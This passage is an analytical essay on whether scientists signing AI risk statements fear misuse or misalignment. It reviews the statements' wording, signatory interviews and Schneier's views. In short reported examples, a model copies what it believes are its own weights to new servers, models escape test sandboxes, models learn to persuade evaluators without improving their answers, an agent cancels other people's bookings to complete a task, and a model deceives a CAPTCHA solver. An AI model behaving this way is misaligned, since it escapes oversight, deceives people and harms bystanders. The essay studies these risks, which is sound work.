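# Misuse or Misalignment: What Scientists Outside Effective Altruism Fear When They Sign AI Risk Statements

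## The statements, the two fears, and who counts as an outsider

Since 2023, nonprofits have published several short statements warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and many scientists have signed them. The signatories include researchers who laid the foundations of modern AI, along with physicists, biologists, climate scientists and people who study nuclear weapons. Many had no known link to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. People who want governments to act on the risk often point to these names as a sign that the worry reaches well beyond that movement.

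Someone who signs a statement on AI risk agrees with its text, but the text may not specify what that person expects to go wrong. One signatory may fear that a terrorist will use a chatbot to design a virus, while another may fear that an AI system will escape its operators' control and nobody will be able to switch it off. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder the terrorist but do little about the runaway system, so a government that looks to the signatories for guidance needs to know which of the two they had in mind.

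### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people intentionally cause with the help of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a 2022 case in which researchers showed that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could generate new biochemical weapons instead. If someone had then made and released one of those compounds to kill people, that would have been misuse, because the model would have done what its user wanted.

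Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, observers could not have told whether the agent had learned to collect the coin or to reach that location. Misalignment can also start with the reward itself. In another experiment in the report, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without improving the answers.

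Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's AI systems have. Much current research therefore uses a definition of alignment that doesn't refer to a system's goals, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." The catastrophe that some signatories describe would require a system that holds on to an aim and works around the people who try to stop it.

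Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself onto rented machines in another country, earn the money to pay for them, and keep running after the company shuts down the original. Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory. In one study covered by the *International AI Safety Report*, a model copied files to new servers after researchers had presented the files to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to the report's February 2026 assessment, existing systems lacked the abilities needed for the full scenario. By October, after models had broken out of badly secured test environments and into outside systems, about 400 scientists were asking for containment standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international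 body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

Misalignment is the usual reason people give for expecting a loss of control, but either can occur without the other. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, yet its makers could switch it off at any time. Conversely, a person could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this possibility, in which misuse leads to loss of control. Casper and colleagues widen "loss of control" further to cover people passively handing over control as well as systems actively taking it.

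A signatory who warns about "losing control" is not necessarily warning about misalignment. Warnings about cyberattacks are just as ambiguous, because whether an attack is misuse or misalignment depends on whose purpose it serves. If an AI agent brings down a power grid, that is misuse if a criminal gang told it to, but misalignment if it acted without orders, for some purpose of its own.

### The wording of three statements

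A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and how bad it gets. None of the three best-known statements contains a complete one, though some include a good deal more detail than others.

The earliest statement is the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures.

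The letter presents the dangers in four questions: whether to let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, whether to automate every job, whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might one day outsmart and replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The first question is the closest to misuse, because people normally spread propaganda on purpose, although the question mentions only machines. Lost jobs are neither misuse nor misalignment. The question about nonhuman minds is the clearest sign that the drafters were worried about AI systems themselves, and an earlier passage about "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody can reliably control also suggests this. The letter does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or war.

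So the letter emphasizes danger from AI systems more than misuse by people, but it leaves open how nonhuman minds might replace people. They might seize power, or employers and governments might gradually hand everything over to them, and someone could sign with either possibility in mind. The proposed remedies address both misuse and misalignment. Watermarks and the tracking of leaked models mostly defend against people, while the request for "aligned" and "loyal" systems concerns how the systems behave.

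Nine days later the Future of Life Institute explicitly added misuse in a set of answers to common questions, which included the drug-design case and a warning about malicious actors. The answers carry a disclaimer that they may not reflect the signatories' views. According to the answers, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several nonprofits, and everyone else first learned of it when asked to sign. The staff added that not all signatories agreed with them completely, and that this was fine. The letter's wording is therefore decent evidence of what a small group of drafters feared, but rather poor evidence of what the other signatories feared.

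The extinction statement followed on May 30, 2023. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that he initiated it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it and collected the signatures. *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

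The statement makes clear how bad the outcome could be, but not who or what would cause it. "Extinction from AI" covers both a terrorist using AI to design a virus and an AI system wiping out humanity for reasons of its own. The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war don't settle which is meant, since people start nuclear wars on purpose and most pandemics begin unintentionally. A short preamble on the center's website refers only to "some of advanced AI's most severe risks."

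The organizers deliberately left out whether the danger comes from people or from machines. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023) of the New York Times, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he gave Fortune a similar reason, saying that in a longer text "people might object to small details." The source of the danger is more than a small detail, and including it would have split the signatories.

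The organizers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then reached the major AI companies, where employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by the time it was published, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of them, including Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had not signed the pause letter. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little doubt that these people agreed to the sentence. It is much harder to establish what they took it to mean, and critics have since faulted the sentence for that vagueness.

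The third text is the superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes the full wording. Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." The announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute has since counted about 134,000 signatures.

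Of the three, this one comes closest to a worry about loss of control. Demanding evidence that a technology is controllable would be odd if losing control weren't part of the concern. Still, the text sets a condition for building something and never describes what would happen if that condition weren't met. "Safely" is also broad enough that a scientist who mostly fears what a dictator would do with superintelligence could sign sincerely, because a machine that obeys a dictator is controllable without being safe for anyone else.

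The announcement is broader than the statement. Hardin lists concerns ranging from economic displacement and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction. In an accompanying comment, Bengio asks for AI systems that are incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use," which covers both fears. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the text as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers believe has a significant chance of causing extinction. These comments do not necessarily reflect the views of the other signatories.

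Whether people sign also depends on what a statement proposes. A comparison on AISafety.info, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, shows that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which proposed no restrictions. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and as of October 2025 none had signed the superintelligence statement. The simpler explanation is that they did not want their product banned, rather than that they feared extinction in May 2023 and no longer did by 2025. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence about what an executive or a scientist fears.

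### Effective altruism and its outsiders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It began among philosophers and charity researchers, and many of its early members gave to global health. Many later came to think that preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, was among the best uses of money, and EA donors became large funders of AI safety work. Some people close to the movement signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's longer list of signatories includes Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty helped inspire EA, and Dustin Moskovitz, the technology entrepreneur whose fortune has paid for much of the movement's work.

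Separating outsiders from insiders helps show how independently the signers reached their views. If fifty people took an idea from the same few books and conferences, their signatures count for less than those of fifty people who reached it separately. Where the signers got the idea doesn't affect whether it is true, but it should affect how much the length of a list sways someone who is undecided.

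An outside signatory is someone whose concern did not come through EA organizations, funding or forums. There are three ways to check this, each with a weakness.

One way to decide who counts as an outsider is by self-description, meaning whether the person accepts or rejects the EA label. This is often easy to find, but labels go in and out of fashion, and someone can absorb all of a movement's arguments without joining it.

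Funding is better documented. If an EA donor has paid for a scientist's laboratory or salary, the scientist has a tie to EA, whether or not he or she identifies with it. But donors look for people who already share their worries, so a grant may well have resulted from the scientist's concern rather than caused it.

Asking how a person's concern began comes closest to testing whether it is independent, but this is also the hardest check to carry out, because the answer usually rests on that person's memory. Krueger, for example, told parliament that in 2012 he learned about deep learning (the method behind nearly all current AI) from Hinton's online lectures and realized that it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He then went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping to find that the experts had good reasons for not being concerned. He said that by then he was "already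 concerned" that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but he did not say where he had picked up that idea, so his testimony doesn't establish whether the concern came from his technical education.

The same person can be an outsider by one check and an insider by another. For example, an imaginary computer scientist might become alarmed after trying GPT-4, having never been to an EA event, and tell a journalist that the movement doesn't appeal to her. A year later, she accepts a grant from an EA donor to study the safety of AI models. She is an outsider by self-description and by how her concern began, but an insider by funding. An imaginary physicist has no EA grant and doesn't call himself an effective altruist, but he first met the argument in a book that a student brought back from an EA reading group. He looks like an outsider unless someone checks how he came across the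 argument.

Whether a signatory counts as an outsider should depend mostly on how their concern began, since that is what independence means. The order of events also helps. The computer scientist was alarmed before she received her grant, so the grant did not cause her alarm, though it may have shaped what she said afterward. She is probably an outsider, but her entry should mention the grant. The physicist's case is doubtful and should be classified that way. Signing a statement organized by an EA-funded group cannot count as a tie by itself, because then hardly any signatories would be outsiders.

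### Soonest, likeliest, worst

If an interviewer asks a scientist what she mainly fears from AI, she might name the danger she expects first, the one she thinks most probable, or the one that would do the most damage, and these can easily differ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she sees a 20 percent chance of someone using AI within five years to make a pathogen that kills a million people, and a 2 percent chance of a misaligned AI system killing all eight billion humans within thirty years. Misuse is then the more immediate danger and ten times as likely, but misalignment would kill 8,000 times as many people. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 200,000 expected deaths from the pathogen and 160 million from the AI system, so by that measure misalignment is 800 times the larger problem. She can therefore honestly tell one newspaper that bad actors worry her most and another that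 runaway AI does.

When the extinction statement came out, Hendrycks placed malicious use among the "immediate AI risks," along with misinformation and disempowerment, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said the world must also confront the risk that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence." He therefore presented misuse as the more immediate risk, but the AI systems themselves as the more severe one. This was his own reading, and the signatories had agreed only to the one-sentence statement.

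The evidence available in 2026 leads people toward the same split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminal groups and state-linked attackers who already use AI in their operations, and treats loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity." Casper and colleagues write that misuse incidents have "grown precipitously," especially in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, while assessments of loss-of-control risk still rely more on prediction than on measurement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on incident records through August 2026, likewise finds misuse and criminal risks already more pronounced.

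We learn very little about people when they say that misuse is the more immediate problem, because anyone who follows the incident records is likely to agree, including people who expect misaligned AI to end humanity. We learn more from which outcome they think would be worst. Their view of what is likely is useful only if they name the event they mean, since misuse includes both a wave of AI-assisted fraud, which is nearly certain, and an AI-assisted pandemic, which is not.

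For the same reason, the labels "misuse-centered" and "misalignment-centered" are meaningful only if we specify which reading of "main" we are using. A misuse-centered scientist ranks deliberate human use of AI as the main danger, while a misalignment-centered scientist ranks AI systems with unintended goals first. The scientist with the invented numbers is misuse-centered on two of the readings and misalignment-centered on the third.

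### The case record

To allow fair comparison, each signatory's case record holds the same six facts. Krueger's testimony is enough to fill in a record, and it shows where the gaps tend to be.

| Entry | Krueger, from his testimony |
|---|---|
| Statements signed | The extinction statement, which he says he initiated |
| Soonest danger named | Superintelligent AI, about five years away if nothing changes |
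| Likeliest danger named | No ranking by likelihood |
| Worst outcome named | Human extinction |
| AI takeover | Affirmed |
| Change over time | None that he reports; concerned since at least 2012 |

AI takeover here means that AI systems end up with the power to decide humanity's future, against people's wishes or without their say. A scientist affirms it by treating it as a real possibility, doubts it by calling it improbable or poorly supported, and denies it by ruling it out. Krueger affirms it. He argued that developers can give an AI system the goals they want only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to divert the resources people need to survive toward its own goals. Even if companies kept control at first, he would still expect AI to replace people throughout society, with political power passing to systems that decide too quickly for humans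 to take a meaningful part.

His opening remarks don't mention terrorists or hackers. He had a few minutes in front of legislators and used them for what he considered most urgent, so the omission does not show that he thinks misuse is unimportant. Similarly, a biologist who talks only about pathogens may think AI takeover is nonsense, or she may be sticking to what she knows. A record of scientists' views should therefore list silence separately from doubt and denial.

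The entry for change over time needs dates. When the pause letter came out, GPT-4 was among the strongest models in public use. By October 2026, scientists were writing about models that had already broken into other people's computers. A researcher who called takeover far-fetched in the spring of 2023 may hold a different view now, so an old interview isn't enough to establish what they currently think.

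## The pause letter: what its early signatories told interviewers

In April and May 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. They reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023), which they wrote for a course on applying data science and AI. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers before it published the letter. Much of the public then assumed that the early signatories supported the letter wholeheartedly, but Struckman and Kupiec doubted this.

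The interviewers emailed the first hundred signatories who had public email addresses. They then added nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, because email from an MIT address was sure to reach them. They asked for a 30-minute interview and offered two questionnaires to anyone without the time. The 143 emails led to 37 contributions, including conversations with 21 people. Retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives took part, and all of them approved how the paper represented them.

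Hardly any of the early signatories interviewed had signed hoping for a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe anybody who signed expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. An anonymous signatory admitted not having read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said nobody agrees with everything in such a document. "You weigh it up," he explained, and on average the letter matched his beliefs.

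The early signatories wanted attention, though from different people. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, had in mind regulators, who he said could make a difference where a thousand signatures could not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious while their competitors rushed ahead. Others hoped to reach the public. A signatory could have any of these reasons without sharing the drafters' ideas about how AI might cause a disaster. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about," a phrase they took from one anonymous respondent.

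### What they feared

Nearly all the worries started from the complaint that companies were releasing systems nobody understood. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, said that experts often have "no idea" what the models are doing. Alessandro Saffiotti, a professor of computer science at Örebro University in Sweden, thought people were building systems too complex to understand or control, and might still use them in ways that directly affect human lives and the planet. Winfield called the approach "just bad engineering" and asked Struckman to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things.

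Beyond that, the answers varied. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, feared that disinformation would get so bad that people could believe only what they heard face to face. Rojas objected to companies that present a chatbot as a personal coach, because people form strong bonds with coaches. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, pointed out that AI can replace people in many creative jobs without coming close to human cognition, because it only has to be good enough. Reiner said that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation-states. Winfield was angry that these companies made fortunes from publicly funded science while paying very little to the workers who screen disturbing posts for them.

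Some interviewees also cited bad actors as a concern. Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice president who was interviewed but had not signed the letter, said "I regret it" about his team's work on facial recognition. In 2015 the team was excited to make the technology widely available, and it had not occurred to them that government agencies might use it to harm citizens.

Kuo's example is misuse, but most of the other worries are neither misuse nor misalignment. When a publisher replaces its illustrators with an image generator, they lose their jobs even though the publisher means no harm and the generator works as intended. Neither term fits a company that becomes more powerful than most governments by selling good software. Winfield's complaint about bad engineering is mainly about negligence, as when a bridge collapses because nobody tested it.

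The word "misinformation" covers several of these cases, so someone who tells an interviewer that it is the main worry could mean any of them. A propagandist who orders a thousand fake news stories from a chatbot is misusing it. A chatbot that invents a court ruling has malfunctioned, without necessarily pursuing any goal. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, complained of algorithms that show people whatever "will maximize profit." Those algorithms do what their owners want, at the expense of everyone else.

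*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a commentary on the letter's reception, describes an "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those most concerned about what powerful AI might do later. That dispute is about when harm occurs, which is separate from who causes it. Misuse, for example, includes both phishing today and a possible AI-assisted pandemic in the future. Many of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's paper were mostly worried about present harms, even though the institute behind the letter is best known for its focus on future risks.

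However, their complaint about opaque systems overlaps with the case for fearing misalignment. If engineers can't tell why a system acts as it does, they also can't check what it is aiming at. Many of these signatories therefore accepted an important premise of that case, even though they did not expect catastrophe.

### Five signatories of the same letter

Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the early signature list, includes five people whose interviews show that two signatures on the same letter may have little in common.

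Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but he signed it because he saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told Struckman, adding that he wasn't saying whether it was coming. He explicitly took no position on AI takeover, which is different from doubting it. He feared things that had already begun. He expected phishing emails to improve faster than people learned to recognize them. He thought algorithms were already showing people "different realities," and that automation had put part of the working class out of work and was about to reach white-collar jobs. Of these fears, only the phishing is clearly about misuse.

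Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor at the University of Massachusetts, came closest to describing misalignment. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The designer writes an objective function, a formula that scores what the system does, and hopes that the highest-scoring behavior will be what he or she wants. Training then finds high-scoring behavior, but, in Barto's words, "you don't know beforehand what the optima are going to be." Struckman and Kupiec illustrate the problem with a racing game. An AI player told to maximize its score may drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course.

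Barto had written about this in the last section of his textbook and credited the point to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener died in 1964, decades before effective altruism existed. Barto's concern came from the literature of his own field, which makes him a well-documented outsider.

In the interview, he talked about propagandists who would use AI to manipulate politics and chatbots that, unlike a respectable journalist, don't retract their errors. He did not take the argument as far as catastrophe. He also compared AI companies to a civil engineer who builds a new kind of bridge and lets the public try it out. *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, from heise online, reports that he was still making that comparison in 2025, after winning the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates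 AI's future*, Brodsky's interview for IBM, likewise portrays him as wary of both hype and fear.

Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT and once spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology." It seemed to him "a sure thing" that many countries would adapt the models for war, and that the advantage this gave the leader would create an arms race. He had supported open-source software all his life, but now found it deeply uncomfortable to think about whether companies should release these models openly. Isola is misuse-centered, and by calling the outcome "a sure thing" he gave a rough probability, which few of the others did. He didn't argue that an arms race might also tempt governments to deploy systems they can't control.

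Rosman described misuse ranging from scams to mass killing. Criminals could clone a voice from a short recording and convince parents that their child had been kidnapped. He also feared that people would use AI to make "toxic agents that could kill large amounts of people." He cited an experiment in which researchers had used language models to synthesize ibuprofen, and saw little to stop someone from doing the same with a more dangerous substance. One of his remedies was to keep the largest models away from the general public, which makes sense if the danger comes from the people who use them.

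Even so, some of what Rosman said is consistent with a fear of misaligned AI. Software developers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it. With AI, he said, there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right." People who expect a superintelligent system to resist correction often give the same warning, because a system that has already escaped can't be patched. But the warning applies equally to a released pathogen, and Rosman didn't say which he meant.

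James Koppel, who runs a business that trains software engineers, was the interviewee most worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. He thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind. He understood that other signatories didn't share his view, and he said the letter was meant to get as many people as possible on board "with some common ground."

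Vardi, Barto, Isola and Rosman also signed the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's list. It appeared three to five weeks after they spoke to the students, and they may not have changed their minds in between. Rosman had already described how AI could kill a great many people without being misaligned. Vardi had already signed the pause letter, despite rejecting most of it, because he thought it would do some good. Adding up the two lists of signatories counts these four people twice, though none of them had told the students that AI takeover was the main danger.

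### Gary Marcus and "mediocre AI"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is number 26 on the early list. He explained his signature in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay he published while the letter was still under embargo. In it, he argues that people had confused two separate dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that can do most of what human minds can do. By "AGI risk" he means the risk of superintelligent machines beyond human control. He didn't think this was imminent, because he didn't believe language models had much to do with AGI.

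In the near term, he worried about mediocre AI, which is unreliable but used by enormous numbers of people and connected to everything. He argued that how much damage someone can do depends less on intelligence than on power, which often comes from access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes, for example, could destroy the world. Likewise, a language model that can operate other software and deal with people could be dangerous without being brilliant. Adept, a startup, had just raised $350 million to let language models use practically any program.

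Marcus then turns to the people who might exploit such a system. OpenAI had reported that a model tricked a human into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. He reasons that a criminal could do a lot with a model capable of that. He quotes a new report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which warned that language models would make online fraud faster and more convincing and might help terrorists gather information. In his worst case, such terrorism combines with mass propaganda and leads to nuclear war, or to the deliberate release of pathogens worse than the one that caused Covid-19. He doesn't expect this to kill everyone, and says only that the probability isn't zero.

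That threat model for misuse is more complete than any in the three statements. But Marcus does not treat misuse and misalignment as alternatives. "The real issue is control," he writes, and he describes today's language models as a dress rehearsal for future systems that might be even harder to control. He also rejects the demand to rank AI against other threats, pointing out that doctors should work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

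Consistent with the essay, Marcus didn't sign the extinction statement when it came out two months later, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," because the scenarios weren't concrete enough. His signature on the pause letter was evidence of real alarm, but he didn't expect AI to wipe out humanity.

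The table records what the six said between March and June 2023.

| Signatory | Soonest danger named | Likeliest danger named | Worst outcome named | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi | Phishing, polarization, lost jobs | No ranking | None | Left open |
| Barto | Untested products, propaganda | No ranking | None | Silent |
| Isola | No ranking | Military use | None | Silent |
| Rosman | Scams, reckless releases | No ranking | Mass killing with toxic agents | Silent |
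| Koppel | No ranking | No ranking | Human extinction | Implied, without the steps |
| Marcus | Unreliable AI in wide use, criminals | No ranking | Nuclear war or a pandemic, through terrorism | Doubted for the near term |

Only Koppel looks misalignment-centered, if "main" is taken to mean worst, and the paper doesn't report how he thought extinction would happen. Isola is misuse-centered when judged by which risk seemed most likely, and Rosman and Marcus are when judged by the worst outcome they named. Vardi and Barto fit neither label. Barto is the hardest to place because he gave the clearest explanation of misalignment but then spent most of his time on careless companies and propaganda.

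### How far to trust the study

The questionnaires asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with a statement that addresses the choice between the two fears almost directly: "Unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI." Struckman and Kupiec published the ratings only as a bar chart with no readable values and don't discuss the result in their text, so there is no number to cite. Even a readable result would have to be interpreted with care, because the chart may represent few more than the 16 of 37 people who contributed only in writing, and "greater" could mean sooner, more likely or worse.

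The interviews themselves have a more serious problem. Struckman and Kupiec write that they asked people about the "immediate and non-theoretical" sides of AI that they found most disturbing. That question will lead people to talk about scams and lost jobs, including some who also worry about superintelligence. The interviews are good evidence that these signatories cared about present harms, but weaker evidence that they dismissed AI takeover. Most of them should be recorded as having said nothing about takeover.

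The respondents were also self-selected. About three-quarters of the people emailed didn't contribute, and those who did may have been the ones with reservations to explain. The early list includes people who work on existential risk for a living, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but Struckman and Kupiec quote neither of them by name. They mostly quote professors and engineers with other jobs, so the paper is a poor guide to the signatories as a whole but a better one to outsiders. Neither questionnaire included a question about how a person's concern about AI had begun. Barto volunteered an answer, but it's unclear from the paper where Koppel, for instance, first came across the idea of extinction.

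Roughly 43 of the 143 emails were the extra ones to MIT, so MIT's views are probably overrepresented. Isola, Rojas and Tenka all worked or studied there, and Koppel had earned his doctorate there.

The paper was not peer-reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size" and "unabashed sampling bias." They rarely say how many signatories held a view, writing "many" or "several" instead, and they give no figure for their important claim about a "large majority." They also say the letter has more than 50,000 signatures, whereas the Future of Life Institute's own page shows 31,810. The individual quotations deserve more confidence than the generalizations, because the interviewees checked what the paper said about them, but nobody outside the project checked the totals.

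A later and far larger survey found a similar pattern among AI researchers in general. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports 3,718 answers to an open question about what worried researchers most. Only 3 percent named existential risk. More named controlling or aligning future advanced AI, and many more named how people would use AI once it left the lab. Because the question asked for a single greatest worry, a researcher could take extinction seriously and still answer with something else. Most respondents had presumably never signed an AI risk statement, so the survey can't show what the signatories thought. But it makes it less likely that Struckman and Kupiec happened to reach an unusual group of professors.

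## Bruce Schneier and Scott Aaronson: two signatories who did not put AI takeover first

Bruce Schneier and Scott Aaronson both signed the extinction statement and have explained at length on their blogs what they fear from AI. Schneier is a computer security expert who teaches public policy at Harvard. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, best known for his work on quantum computing. Unlike the early signatories of the pause letter, who had answered questions that steered them toward present harms, Schneier and Aaronson chose their own subjects and returned to them over several years. Neither put AI takeover first, but they disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

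### Schneier and the word "extinction"

Two days after the statement appeared, Schneier published a post called *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, in which he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had been surprised by headlines from the New York Times and the BBC reporting that experts thought AI could lead to extinction, since his signature seemed to make him one of those experts.

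Schneier explained that he had read the sentence as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he agreed that all three belonged "in the same bucket," as risks to take seriously without panicking. He thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar." He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" instead.

His reading has some basis. The pandemics people remember killed millions but left most of humanity alive, so anyone who judges the danger by the statement's comparisons will picture a terrible disaster rather than extinction. Because the statement was deliberately short, at least one expert signed it while rejecting the outcome it named.

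Schneier had been thinking of a talk he gave that spring at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, where he argued that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of governance. With technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, he said, "misaligned incentives and hacking" could have catastrophic consequences. "Misaligned" refers here to people and companies whose interests conflict with everyone else's, not to AI systems with unintended goals.

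His post also quotes his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), in which he said he was "less worried about AI" and saw fear of it mostly as a reflection of our own society. He argued that most of the risks of a driverless car already exist in an internet-connected car with a human driver. He also expected plenty of warning because, following the roboticist Rodney Brooks, he thought people would have to deal with merely annoying machines long before belligerent ones.

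Schneier worried that AI and robots affect the physical world directly and are "vulnerable to class breaks." A class break is an attack that works on every system of the same kind. A burglar has to pick each house's lock separately, but a hacker who finds a flaw in software shared by a million cars may be able to attack all of them remotely. Every copy of an AI model likewise has the same weights, so a prompt that gets one copy to ignore its safety rules is likely to work on the others.

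This is a fairly clear threat model for misuse. An attacker finds a flaw that many machines share, takes control of them all at once, and makes them crash or shut down. The death toll depends on what the machines control. An attack on cars, pacemakers and power stations could be catastrophic, but it would not kill everyone.

Schneier also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They had written that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still some way off, and that more urgent harms deserved more weight. Schneier ended the post by telling himself to stop signing group statements. He regretted signing a statement that used the word "extinction," but he did not take back his view that AI could be catastrophic.

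### The endorsement of a book on extinction

In 2025 Schneier endorsed a book whose title seems to contradict all this, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, and has been warning about superintelligence for about 25 years.

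In his endorsement, Schneier calls the book "sober but highly readable" and says it is about "the very real risks of AI." He adds that both "skeptics and believers" need to understand the arguments and work to make AI more beneficial than harmful. A skeptic could have written all of this, but Yudkowsky and Soares print only the first sentence on the front page of the book's website, which makes Schneier look more like a believer.

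MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* treats the endorsements as a sign that more people than expected are willing to say publicly that the extinction threat is credible. That is true of only some endorsers. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general whose praise appears on the same website, says he is skeptical that AI's current path will lead to human extinction. People could evidently endorse the book without accepting its thesis, so Schneier's endorsement doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

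### Hackers, genies and monopolies

Schneier's essays from 2026 are better evidence of what he thinks now. In them he repeatedly writes that AI removes the need for skill. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he recalls seven hackers who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Few people could have made that claim then. The number of potential attackers grew when amateurs with little understanding of computers began using attack tools that others had written, and it grew again now that most AI systems can carry out attacks automatically.

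In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier argues that AI gives average criminals "an outsized advantage," even if the best human hackers are still better than AI for now. An AI agent that is no more sophisticated than a person can still be useful to a criminal if it is faster or can attack more targets.

His other main subject is AI systems that cause harm without anyone telling them to. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan compare AI agents to the genies of folklore, which grant a wish exactly as worded and leave the wisher regretting it. They mention a user who asked an agent for a place in a full gym class, which the agent got by canceling other people's reservations. By the definition used here, this is misalignment, because the user wanted a place, but not by whatever means it took. This kind of misalignment doesn't require a machine that seeks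 power, and Schneier blames the people who set the goal.

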